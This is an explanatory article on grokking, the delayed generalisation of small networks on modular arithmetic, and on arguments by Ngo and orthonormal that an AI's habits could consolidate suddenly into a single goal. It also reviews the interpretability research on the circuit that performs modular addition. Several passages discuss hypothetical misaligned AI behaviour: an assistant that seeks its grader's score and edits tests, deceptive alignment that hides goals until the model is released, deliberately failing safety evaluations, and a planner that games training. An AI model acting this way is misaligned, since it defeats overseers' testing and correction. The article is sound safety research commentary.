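# Grokking as a model of sudden goal formation in neural networks

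## What is grokking, and what would it mean for a network's goals to consolidate?

Grokking occurs when a neural network fits its training data, shows no progress on new data for a long time, and then generalises. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), a paper from OpenAI, described it in very small networks learning arithmetic. The word comes from the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein, who used it for an understanding so complete that the observer merges with the thing observed. Some writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, have since used grokking as a model for how a network's scattered habits of behaviour might turn into one objective, which is much harder to observe.

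### How a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training data are examples paired with the right answers, and the loss is a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly calculating which small change to each weight would reduce it, then making those changes. Developers often save copies of the network, called checkpoints, during training.

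A low loss on the training data does not show that the network has learned anything general. Developers therefore also score the network on held-out data (or validation or test data), which are examples it never trains on. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives an example using arithmetic modulo 5, where counting returns to 0 after 4. Suppose the training data contain 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. One set of weights might store those three answers and give no sensible answer for 2 + 4, while another might compute the sum and give 1. The first is called a memorising solution and the second a general solution. Both have the same training loss, so only held-out data can distinguish them.

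When the training loss keeps falling while the held-out loss rises, the network is overfitting, and engineers usually stop training. A common precaution is weight decay, a penalty that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. A weight then stays large only if shrinking it would raise the training loss. Weight decay reduces the parameter norm, which is the overall size of the weights.

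### The original experiment

Power and colleagues gave their networks tables of equations with some entries missing. The best-known run used division modulo 97. Modular arithmetic works like a clock face, on which 11 + 2 makes 1, except that this clock has 97 numbers. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. The team trained the network on a random half of the table's 9,312 equations and withheld the rest. The network was a transformer, the design behind today's language models, with two layers and about 400,000 weights.

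Training accuracy came close to 100% in fewer than 1,000 steps. Held-out accuracy stayed near chance, about one right answer in 97, until roughly step 100,000, and approached 100% only near step 1,000,000. Held-out loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, and only then started to fall. Researchers would ordinarily have stopped the run long before then. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), the team discovered the effect because a member went on vacation and forgot to stop the training.

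The size of the effect depends heavily on the set-up. The gap between the two accuracy curves shrank when the training set held more of the table and grew quickly when it held less. On a second task, combining permutations of five objects, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50% when the training set held around 25 to 30% of the table, while the time needed to fit the training set barely changed. Weight decay more than halved the amount of data the network needed, compared with most of the other adjustments the team tried. Power and colleagues deliberately left it out of the division run to show how late generalisation can begin. On one of their harder formulas, the networks never generalised within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95% of the table.

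A network that has memorised its data does not always go on to grok. Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, trained 25 one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, with weight decay, for 50,000 passes through the training set. Only 8 got above 95% accuracy on held-out sums, but all 25 did when given a second layer.

### Delay, abruptness and hidden progress

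Researchers have no strict definition of grokking. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, observe that the literature treats a run as more "grokking-like" when the gap between training and test performance is longer, the training fit is closer to perfect, and the jump in test performance is steeper. Accounts of what happens inside the network add slow internal change while measured performance stays flat. The word therefore covers several properties, and an argument that uses it may depend on only one of them.

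Delay is the stretch of training between fitting the training data and generalising. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measures it as the number of passes through the data between 99% training accuracy and 98% validation accuracy, with zero meaning no grokking. Zhao prefers the ratio of the second time to the first, which is about a thousand for the division run. Delay can occur without a sudden jump or hidden progress. For example, a network might fit its training set by step 1,000 and then stop changing until an engineer switches on weight decay at step 50,000. Held-out accuracy might then climb by one percentage point every thousand steps, exactly in line with the structure forming inside the network.

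Abruptness is how short the change in outward behaviour is compared with the training before it. It can occur without the other two. Suppose a language model trains only on English for 20,000 steps, and then its developers add French. Within a few hundred steps it handles French well, and equally well on sentences inside and outside the training set. This change is abrupt, but the model never went through a period of fitting French without generalising, and no French was accumulating in its weights beforehand.

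Hidden progress is gradual internal change that doesn't show in a network's performance. For example, a network learning to predict chess moves might improve smoothly and equally on the games it trained on and on new ones, while some of its weights slowly change to detect a type of endgame too rare to noticeably affect its overall accuracy. This progress may never lead to a sudden jump in performance.

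Real networks can also improve abruptly after hidden progress, without a delay between fitting the training data and generalising. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a sequence, drawing fresh examples at every step. The network had no fixed training set to memorise, so test loss could not lag behind training loss, and the two practically coincided. The loss still sat on a plateau and then dropped suddenly. Before the drop, the network's attention (the mechanism that determines which earlier symbols feed into each output) had been shifting gradually towards the right symbols. When Gopalani and Hu artificially strengthened attention to those symbols, the plateau ended sooner, and when they weakened it, the plateau lasted longer.

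The division run of Power and colleagues is almost the reverse, because generalization came very late but may not have been abrupt. Held-out accuracy seems to shoot up on their plot, but the horizontal axis is logarithmic, so the stretch from 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps looks no longer than the one from 1,000 to 10,000. In actual steps, the climb from chance to near-perfect accuracy took several times longer than all the training before it. Other runs may well be steeper, but the plot that made grokking famous is much better evidence that networks can generalize late than that they do so suddenly.

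The way a network is scored can also make gradual improvement look sudden. Zhao points out that the probability a network assigns to the correct answer could rise from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test question while its accuracy stayed at zero, so long as some wrong answer kept a slightly higher probability. A little more improvement would then make every answer correct, and accuracy would jump even though the probability had risen gradually.

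Similar curves can also have different causes. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, studied a model simple enough to solve with equations, in which one feature is weak but perfectly reliable and hundreds of others are pure noise. The model fits its training examples early by using chance patterns in the noise, and learns the reliable feature later. In some conditions, it still scores below the target on new data when it has nearly finished learning that feature, because leftover noise interferes. Fitting the data, learning the useful feature and scoring well are therefore separate events, and a flat held-out curve does not show which of them has yet to happen.

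### From dispositions to a goal

A disposition is a tendency to behave a certain way in certain contexts. For example, developers might train a language model to be an assistant in three settings. In conversation, human raters score its replies, and it becomes inclined to please users. In office work, a checker rewards completed jobs, and it becomes inclined to finish tasks. In programming, automatic tests provide the score, and it becomes inclined to write code that passes them. Each tendency is tied to the setting where it was trained. When a situation mixes settings, such as when a user likes a plan that will prevent the task from getting done, the assistant's behavior depends on which setting the situation most resembles.

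Now suppose that after more training the assistant flatters users, finishes tasks and makes tests pass all for a single aim, which is to get a high score from whoever or whatever is grading it. It could behave almost exactly as before in the old settings, but elsewhere it would do things that the three original habits don't predict. It would contradict a user if it had information that the grader rewarded candour. It would leave a job half done if nobody was going to check, and it might edit the tests if that were easier than fixing the code.

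A goal is an objective that steers behaviour across contexts, including unfamiliar ones, and by new means where the old ones fail. Goal consolidation is a change from many context-bound dispositions to one such objective. *Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) describes a closely related process, in which an agent comes to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler values with a broader scope. Consolidation differs in that it begins with habits, which may not count as values. In both cases, the single aim generates the separate tendencies roughly as a rule generates the entries stored in a table.

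It is difficult to decide whether a system has a goal in this sense. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) critically examines an influential approach that looks only at behaviour. On this approach, a mouse in a maze is directed at cheese to the extent that the hypothesis "it is trying to reach the cheese" predicts its moves well. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that if the cheese is removed, a mouse looking for it is indistinguishable from one wandering at random. The mouse's moves also don't show whether it is after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. Both problems arise with the assistant. As long as pleasing users, finishing tasks and passing tests all earn high scores, the single aim and the three habits predict the same actions. Even once those predictions diverge, the aim might be a high score, human approval, or continued deployment.

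People also disagree about what a goal is. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) distinguishes goal realism, the view that a goal is a real structure inside the system that causes and explains its behaviour, from goal reductionism, the view that talk of goals only summarises patterns of behaviour.

The definition of consolidation doesn't specify how fast it happens. It could be slow and visible throughout, with the assistant's three habits blending a little more each week. Calling it grokking-like adds claims that it happens late, suddenly, or after a long build-up that isn't visible in behaviour, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

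### Why the timing matters

Developers cannot run every safety test on every checkpoint, and the version they test is not always the version they release. For Grok 4.20, which is unrelated to grokking despite its name, xAI gave outside evaluators an early snapshot to test which requests the model refuses. The results in xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) come from the final version unless noted otherwise. For an earlier model, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports evaluations on a "near-final release checkpoint". *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses a wider gap at OpenAI, which tested o1 for dangerous capabilities using an earlier checkpoint that followed instructions less well than the released one. These cases show that gaps between testing and release are normal, though none involves any sign of a changed goal.

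The gap matters more if the change is abrupt. If the assistant's habits merged gradually, a checkpoint from shortly before release would already show most of the result. If they merged abruptly, testers could examine an assistant with three separate habits and approve the release of one with a single aim. Delay makes this worse, because testers cannot tell from good behaviour in the training settings that a change is coming. In the division run, training accuracy was near-perfect hundreds of thousands of steps before held-out accuracy caught up. Hidden progress is more hopeful, since testers would have something to measure inside the network before its behaviour changed.

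Testing after the change is also difficult, because a system with misaligned internal goals might behave well, or fail a safety-relevant test on purpose, when doing so serves those goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises this possibility and proposes combining behavioural tests with measurements of the network's internal activity.

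Even a correct verdict on one checkpoint may not hold for later ones. All 25 of the ordinary two-layer networks that Hampton and colleagues trained eventually exceeded 95% accuracy on held-out sums, but 22 of them fell to 95% or lower at some later checkpoint. When training ended, 23 of the 25 were above 95%.

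## Who has argued that goals could form the way grokking does?

The two main proposals come from Richard Ngo, the alignment researcher who wrote *Value systematization*, and from a pseudonymous forum writer called orthonormal. Ngo asks how an agent's values might become simpler. Orthonormal asks when a circuit that can plan becomes cheaper than a store of memorised behaviour, a circuit being a part of a network's weights that carries out one identifiable computation. Both took grokking as a model, but they borrowed different parts of it. (Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, has put it to a third use, as evidence that training reaches much the same solution by whatever route.)

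### Ngo: simpler and broader values

Ngo starts with beliefs, because the history of science has clear examples of people replacing a set of beliefs with simpler ones that covered more. Physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity, and biologists came to see most animal behaviour as examples of traits that help animals reproduce. In 2023, Ngo thought no AI system had yet done this with high-level beliefs, and he offered grokking as perhaps the closest thing. A network that stops memorizing sums and starts computing them also replaces many stored answers with one rule. Value systematization is the same process applied to what an agent wants, so Ngo's shortest summary of it is "grokking values", a phrase he immediately calls very vague.

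Ngo defines a value as a concept that an agent finds desirable in itself, such as freedom or respect. A value with a wide enough scope functions as a goal. Beliefs have to fit the evidence, but evidence can't determine what an agent wants. Conservatism, Ngo's word for preserving the values and goals that the agent already has, keeps values stable, while a preference for simplicity can change them. His example of people who care far more about simplicity is utilitarians, who start from roughly the same moral intuitions as everyone else and end up caring mainly about maximising welfare. This gives them clear answers where the intuitions were ill-defined but also commits them to conclusions that most people reject. Someone who combines several worries about damage to nature into an identity as an environmentalist gives up much less of their existing values.

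Ngo considers this process the most plausible way for AGI (AI that can do tasks across a wide range of domains) to acquire broad misaligned goals. Early in training, such a system would pick up values close to whatever earned it reward. These would include values users approve of, such as honesty, and values they reward by mistake, such as appearing trustworthy when the trust is undeserved. Ngo expects the system to behave acceptably at this stage, since a serious betrayal would conflict with many of its values at once. Systematization could remove that protection. For example, a system that values emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy might come to treat both as cases of gaining influence over humans. Systematization could also turn out well, since a system that values obedience and human morality might arrive at doing what the human would have wanted in some idealised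 setting.

In another of Ngo's examples, obedience and appearing trustworthy might turn into a desire for high reward, much as the assistant's three habits merged into an aim of getting high scores. Ngo doubts that the process would end there, because "high reward" has no clear meaning once training stops and nobody is scoring anything. He expects further systematization to push the system towards values that stay well defined in more situations, such as outcomes in the real world. If he is right, a test for score-seeking could detect one stage of the process and miss the next.

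Ngo admits that it is hard to connect any of this to the weights of a real network. Gradient descent is conservative because it moves in small steps, and networks tend towards simple solutions, especially with weight decay. But the distance between weights is a poor measure of how much a system's values have changed. If a system stopped wanting honesty for its own sake and merely found it useful, most of its behaviour could stay the same. Simplicity is also hard to measure. One broad value may be shorter to state than ten narrow ones, but acting on it may take more complicated strategies, so the network as a whole might not be much simpler. Ngo also describes an opposite process, value concretization, in which values become narrower.

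Ngo's remark about pace concerns deceptive alignment, in which a system with misaligned aims behaves well so that it can pursue them later. He thinks deception could arise through "a fairly continuous process", in which a system's values shift and it keeps behaving as before, but for a different reason. Other writers tend to treat a model as either deceptive or not. Ngo also suggests that unfamiliar inputs might trigger the shift, much as a politician might think seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election. The shift could then happen after release, when developers no longer have a training run to watch.

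The longest dispute in the comments on Ngo's post is about why an agent would accept this change. One commenter asked why an agent that cares about three things would rewrite itself to care about a fourth that happens to generate them, when it could use the fourth as a shortcut in planning and keep checking the results against the original three. Ngo answered that the original values are usually too poorly defined for that. For example, someone with two conflicting moral rules has no procedure for choosing between them, and adopting a procedure can change what the rules mean. They also disagreed about an agent that values one particular gear, which happens to drive a piston. The gear keeps shedding atoms and gaining new ones until "this gear" has no clear boundary, and the agent settles on valuing whichever gear drives the piston. Ngo counted that as a change of values, while the commenter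 thought the agent had only found out what it valued all along.

This objection is strongest against the idea that an agent changes its values by reasoning about them, since such an agent might well decline to give them up. Gradient descent changes weights whether or not the agent would endorse the result. Ngo allows for both routes, but only gradient descent is much like grokking. The commenter had a different objection to that route, which is that people mostly systematize their values by doing moral philosophy, and this tells us little about a training algorithm. That seems right, but it only removes some of the support for Ngo's view and doesn't show that gradient descent couldn't systematize values too.

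### Orthonormal: a planner that takes over piece by piece

Nanda and Lieberum (2022), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, worked out the algorithm that a small network uses once it has grokked modular addition. In a comment, Orthonormal called this some of the most significant alignment work in recent years. Nanda replied that he wouldn't rank it that highly himself and asked why Orthonormal did. Orthonormal answered that December with an argument about planning.

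Imagine that developers train an agent by reward in a rich environment until it has memorised an extremely complicated policy, which is a rule giving an action for every situation. They then keep training. Somewhere in the network a circuit forms that can exploit regularities in the environment to make plans. At first its plans agree with the memorised policy only in a few straightforward situations. Even there, the network could use the planner and drop the memorised entries without any change in what the agent does. Orthonormal's condition for this to make the network simpler is:

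complexity of the memorised policy in those situations > complexity of the planner + complexity of describing those situations

Suppose the memorised policy for some set of situations takes 100 units of complexity, the planner takes 60, and a description of when to use the planner takes 10. Replacing the memorised policy with the planner then reduces the total from 100 units to 70. For a smaller set, where the memorised policy takes 50 units and the description takes 5, the planner and description would take 65, so the network is simpler if it keeps the memorised policy. The same is true if the planner could replace 100 units of memorised policy, but only in scattered situations that took 45 units to describe, because the total would then be 105.

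The condition counts the planner's full description length every time, but the network only has to build the planner once. After the first handover, the smaller set needs just 5 more units of description to replace 50 units of memory. Piecemeal replacement could therefore still produce a rush, with one large step followed by many small ones. The large step is the problem, because gradient descent has to build the planner a little at a time, and a half-built planner that takes up 30 units and cannot yet plan saves nothing. The inequality only compares the network before and after, so it is no reason to think that training can get from one to the other.

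Orthonormal calls the result a mesa-optimizer, meaning a system that arises through training and itself searches for ways to achieve an objective. Because training selected it only for matching the policy, its preferences about anything else are arbitrary. Orthonormal worries most about a planner so much better than the older machinery that it has spare capacity. It might use that capacity to work out how training selects it, then behave as training requires until the developers release the model. Orthonormal's precedent is human evolution. Our ancestors went from small tribes to a global civilisation very quickly, which orthonormal attributes more to culture beginning to accumulate than to a genetic change.

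This part of the argument fits badly with the inequality. If the memorised policy is already optimal, a planner can match it but not beat it, so behaviour stays the same and simplicity is the only gain. If the planner is much better than what it replaces, the agent's scores go up and developers can see the change. Orthonormal's disaster story places the planner inside an obscure subtask of a large model, where the developers notice good results but no sign of general intelligence. That could happen, but the improvement is then visible, and the story relies on the developers misreading it.

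Pressure towards simplicity could also produce a capable planner that has no single goal and pursues different things in different contexts. Suppose the assistant's three habits come to share one planner that takes 60 units to specify, plus 3 for its aim in each setting. The total is 69 units, against 189 for three separate planners. Giving the shared planner a single aim would save only 6 more units.

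### Five premises

Together the two proposals suggest an argument for grokking-like goal consolidation that neither author sets out in full:

1. Many separate dispositions can fit the training data.
2. One objective would fit the data equally well.
3. Training favours the single objective because it is cheaper.
4. The single objective builds up while outward behaviour stays the same.
5. Once it is complete, it takes over quickly.

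The first is the least contentious. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) expect that the programs networks learn will often behave like collections of partial programs and rules of thumb. They also defend something close to the second, but they apply it to solutions in general and don't discuss habits merging into one aim.

Their support for the third premise comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how complexity affects which solutions a learner prefers. Most of its results concern Bayesian inference, in which the learner gives each region of possible weights a probability in light of *n* training examples. A region is more probable when this quantity is smaller:

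*nL* + *λ* log *n*

Here *L* is the average loss of the best solution in the region and *λ* measures its complexity. If two solutions have the same loss, the first terms cancel and the simpler solution is favored. With few examples, the simpler solution can be favored even if its loss is higher. Suppose a simple solution has a *λ* of 10 and a complex one has a *λ* of 30, but the simple solution's loss is higher by 0.01. Its advantage from simplicity is 20 log *n* and its disadvantage from loss is 0.01*n*. With 1,000 examples, these are about 138 and 10. They are equal at just under 20,000 examples, and after that the more accurate solution is favored. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that human values are the more complex solution in such a comparison, and that a simpler, misaligned one could be favored over them.

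This supports the third premise only if gradient descent favors roughly the same solutions as Bayesian inference, which they treat as a hypothesis. It doesn't support the last two premises. The simple solution leads throughout if the losses are equal, and only early on if they are unequal. A single goal that emerges late from many habits would fit neither pattern.

Ngo needs premises 1 and 3 and a loose version of 2. His broad value has to lead to roughly as much reward as the old ones did, but it can override some of them. He also gives a reason to think premise 3 is weaker for AI than for people. Brains have much tighter limits on size and data than artificial networks do, so an AI may have less need to simplify. He needs only part of premise 4, because it is about the period before the values change and he worries that behaviour may stay the same afterwards. He doesn't need premise 5.

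Orthonormal's argument depends on more of the premises. Premise 2 has to hold in exactly the cases where the planner takes over, and premise 3 is the inequality. Premise 4 then almost follows, since each handover changes how the network produces an action but leaves the action the same. But orthonormal's main claim, that a powerful planner could emerge suddenly, also requires premise 5, which the inequality does not establish. Neither author's argument requires delay in the strict sense. Orthonormal thinks the planner would be more dangerous if it formed before the network had overfitted.

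Nanda and Lieberum make the best case for premise 5. When a circuit has several parts, each may be nearly useless without the others, so training improves them only slowly at first. As one part gets better, improving the others helps more, and the circuit forms faster and faster. Nanda and Lieberum speculated that this happens all the time in large models. If a capacity for deception formed this way, a model might go from never trying to deceive anyone to doing it extremely well, with no clumsy attempts for testers to catch. They called this highly speculative and noted that deception might depend on many circuits, in which case it could still develop gradually. In a later review, Nanda made the same point about reasoning, which he considered plausibly a mix of many circuits with separate transitions.

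### Chan's objection

Lawrence Chan, who co-wrote the later paper version of Nanda and Lieberum's analysis, replied to orthonormal that research on grokking doesn't really provide a mechanism for any of this, because the set-ups that produce grokking differ materially from the way developers train large language models. Nanda and Lieberum had already conceded that grokking itself probably wasn't relevant to large models, which rarely see the same data twice, unlike the small networks that grok. In his review, Nanda called grokking "a fragile and transitionary state" that appears only when the settings are just right. With a bit more data the network generalises immediately, and with a bit less it only memorises.

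This weakens some premises more than others. The idea that a planner could be simpler than a table of memorised actions never depended on grokking, and Chan remarked that nearly all the other versions of that story seemed to predate Nanda's work. Premises 4 and 5 are weakened more, because grokking was the worked example of a network that builds a second solution without visible signs and then switches to it. If language models train under different conditions, that example gives little reason to expect them to do the same.

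Chan drew a weaker lesson, that simple general solutions often exist among the possible settings of a network's weights but require many components to align. Weight decay and other pressures, including some from the training method itself, favour these solutions once there is enough data. This adds an obstacle to premise 3 and leaves open how fast the change would be. How quickly a goal could form would then depend heavily on how many new components it required. An assistant that already had a planner and a concept of its grader might need little more than a new connection between them. That change could be quick, but there would be very little hidden progress to measure beforehand.

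## What happens inside a network while it groks?

The fullest answer so far comes from *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), the paper version of Nanda and Lieberum's analysis of one very small network. In it, Nanda, Chan and colleagues confirmed which algorithm the network uses and went back through its training to find when that algorithm appeared.

The network was a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. The team trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest. They set weight decay to 1, a fairly strong setting, and trained for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training set. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but held-out accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000, then rose to nearly 100%.

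### Adding numbers by adding angles

The algorithm treats each number as an angle. Modulo 7, the numbers 0 to 6 are evenly spaced around a circle, about 51.4 degrees apart, so 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 6 is at 308.6. Adding these angles gives 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9. A full turn leads back to the same point on the circle, so the sum lands at 102.9 degrees, the position of 2, which is the correct answer to 3 + 6 modulo 7.

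The network does this in four steps, using sines and cosines. P is the modulus, and w = 2πk/P is the angle between consecutive numbers on a circle. The frequency k is a whole number, equal to how many times the numbers from 0 to P − 1 wind around the circle.

1. The embedding, a table that turns each input symbol into a list of numbers, supplies cos(wa) and sin(wa) for the first input and cos(wb) and sin(wb) for the second.
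2. The middle of the network multiplies these to get the sine and cosine of the combined angle:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. The output weights give each candidate answer c a score:
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)
4. The network adds up these scores over several frequencies, and the candidate with the highest total is its answer.

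For 3 + 6 modulo 7 at frequency 1, the first step gives −0.90 and 0.43 for 3, and 0.62 and −0.78 for 6. The second step turns these into −0.22 and 0.97, the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees. The third step scores each candidate answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and this one. The cosine is largest when the difference is zero, so the right answer gets the top score.

| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
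|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.62. Adding a second frequency raises the right answer to 2 and lowers its neighbours to 0.40, so the lead grows from 0.38 to 1.60. A third would bring the right answer to 3 and every wrong answer to −0.5. The size of the lead matters because the network converts scores into probabilities, and the loss depends on the probability of the right answer.

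Modulo 113, a single frequency scores the correct answer barely higher than some wrong ones. At frequency 14, eight steps come to 112/113 of a turn, so an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. Frequency 35 gives that wrong answer −0.990, so the two scores nearly cancel. But both frequencies give high scores to answers that are wrong by 16 (0.99 and 0.96), so the network needs a third.

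### Evidence that the network works this way

Nanda and colleagues looked for frequencies with a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern down into waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had any real strength in the embedding, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five, which they call the key frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A weighted sum of the five cosines from step 3 accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Most neurons fitted the description too. A single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in activity for 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle layer.

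A good fit doesn't show that the network depends on these waves, so the team also tried ablation, which means deleting part of a computation and measuring how the loss changes. Deleting any one of the key frequencies from the scores raised the loss substantially, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. Deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸, because the rest was slightly harmful noise.

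If the account is right, the final scores should depend on only ten directions in the middle layer's activity, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency. A harsher test removed those ten directions. The loss rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 that would result from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

Four more networks with different random starting weights used the same algorithm, each with three or four key frequencies that mostly differed between networks. Networks trained on 60% or more of the table also used it, and they generalised immediately, so the circuit can form without grokking. The description fits less well for networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons, because their embeddings didn't concentrate on a few frequencies.

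### Restricted loss and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues used the ablations to define two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly during training and track a capability before it shows in performance. To compute each one, they first broke the network's scores for all 12,769 pairs into waves in a and b.

Restricted loss is the loss after deleting every wave except a constant and the 20 terms that make up cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) at the five key frequencies. This isolates the general circuit, so a low restricted loss means that the circuit gives good answers by itself.

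Excluded loss is the loss on the training data after deleting only the key frequencies, which isolates the memorising solution. Memorised answers follow no regular pattern, so they should be spread across many frequencies, and deleting a few should barely affect them. Excluded loss therefore stays low while the network relies on memorised answers. It rises as the general circuit increasingly produces those answers instead, because deleting the key frequencies then does more damage.

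### Three phases

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Held-out loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | flat and high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

Surprisingly, held-out performance jumps during cleanup, after the general circuit has formed. For thousands of epochs before that, the network contains weights that could answer new sums, but the memorising weights contribute to the same scores. Both favour the right answer on training pairs, but on new pairs the memorising weights add enough noise to outweigh the circuit. When Nanda and colleagues removed this noise by keeping only the key frequencies, accuracy rose earlier than in the intact network.

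The parameter norm falls smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup, which suggests weight decay drives both phases. All five networks finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but the timing of the later phases varied between them.

In the main run, about 8,000 epochs passed between the end of memorisation and the start of the jump. Both measures moved throughout this delay while training loss and held-out loss stayed flat, so the network was making hidden progress. The outward change was abrupt by comparison, although cleanup as a whole took 4,600 epochs, about half as long as all the training before it. The inside of the network changed mostly gradually, but restricted loss bent downwards when the jump began, and the weights concentrated on the key frequencies much faster during cleanup than before it.

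The last premise of the argument for grokking-like consolidation was that a single objective takes over quickly once it is complete. In this network, the general circuit took over the training answers slowly, and only the interference from the old solution ended quickly. If an assistant's habits merged in the same way, a single aim would gradually produce a growing share of the assistant's familiar behaviour. The assistant would change suddenly only in unfamiliar situations, once the old habits stopped interfering.

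### Do other networks learn the same circuit?

Later replications have mostly found the same algorithm. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trained a transformer and two simpler networks on arithmetic modulo 97. The transformer's embedding ended with 98.5% of its strength in five frequencies, compared with about 75% for the simpler networks. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) reports a similar ablation that preserved more than 99% of test accuracy in successful runs, even though the main frequencies explained at most about 54% of the variation in neuron activity in its baseline network. Much of the neurons' activity may therefore be irrelevant to the answer. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), an image generator that received its numbers as pictures also grokked and used the same trigonometric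 identities.

Networks can build the circuit in more than one way. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), Zhong and colleagues named the algorithm above the "Clock" in 2023 and found an alternative, the "Pizza". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a set of remainders can identify a number. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. Frequencies narrow down the answer in a similar way. Frequency 14 gives high scores to a set of candidates about eight apart, frequency 35 gives them to a different set, and only the right answer scores highly at every frequency. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) also finds that the two designs are closely related, since the Pizza's internal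 representation is a flattened projection of the more general shape that these networks learn.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how hundreds of crude neurons add up to an accurate answer. They studied a network with two layers and 512 neurons, mostly on addition modulo 23. Each neuron ends up with one frequency. Its contribution to the scores contains the useful cosine from step 3, plus unwanted waves that depend on the neuron's phase, which is the point on the circle where its wave starts. Neurons with the same frequency have phases spread evenly round the circle, so most of the unwanted waves cancel when the network adds them up. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote. For an idealised version of the network, they prove that the score for candidate c is proportional to:

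−1 + (P/2)[c = a + b] + (P/4)([c = 2a] + [c = 2b])

Each square bracket equals 1 if the equation inside it holds modulo P, and 0 otherwise. For 3 + 6 modulo 7, the right answer scores 2.5. The candidates 6 and 5, which are double 3 and double 6 modulo 7, score 0.75, and the rest score −1. In a network like this, the closest wrong answers are predictable, but the right answer always scores highest.

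He and colleagues also explain where a neuron's frequency comes from. The neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. Every frequency grows during training, and its growth speeds up as it gets stronger, so one that starts large and well aligned between the input and output weights soon outgrows the others. This would explain why Nanda and colleagues found different key frequencies in networks with different random starts. The analysis assumes the starting weights are small.

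He and colleagues describe the phases somewhat differently. When they withheld a quarter of the pairs, held-out loss fell sharply while the parameter norm was still rising and weight decay was already pruning the weaker frequencies. From about step 10,000, weight decay dominated and accuracy rose slowly towards 100%. In the one-layer transformer, however, the norm had been falling for thousands of epochs before held-out loss moved. The two experiments differ in architecture, modulus, weight decay and the share of pairs used for training, so it is unclear which difference matters. But a network can build the general solution and clear away the rest at the same time, and the sharp boundary at epoch 9,400 may be specific to one set-up.

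### How gradual is the internal change?

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, tested for hidden progress by replacing the output layer in 20 small networks trained on addition modulo 31. At various points in training, they fitted a new output layer to the hidden neurons' activity, using only the training pairs. The new layer reached 90% accuracy on held-out pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output layer did. During the stretch of training they examined, training accuracy was perfect and training loss varied by less than 8%.

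This is probably better evidence of hidden progress than restricted loss, because it doesn't require knowing the key frequencies. But the training method was unusual. Apart from weight decay, each update moved the weights by a fixed distance however small the gradient was, so a flat loss did not slow the weights down. Ordinary training may allow less hidden progress while the loss is flat.

*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) makes a similar separation in several standard examples of grokking. It finds that the internal features improve gradually and persistently, but more slowly than the output layer adjusts to them. The same check showed that an earlier paper's report of grokking on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, was a false case. The features there had deteriorated early because of a poor training set-up, which made generalisation look delayed.

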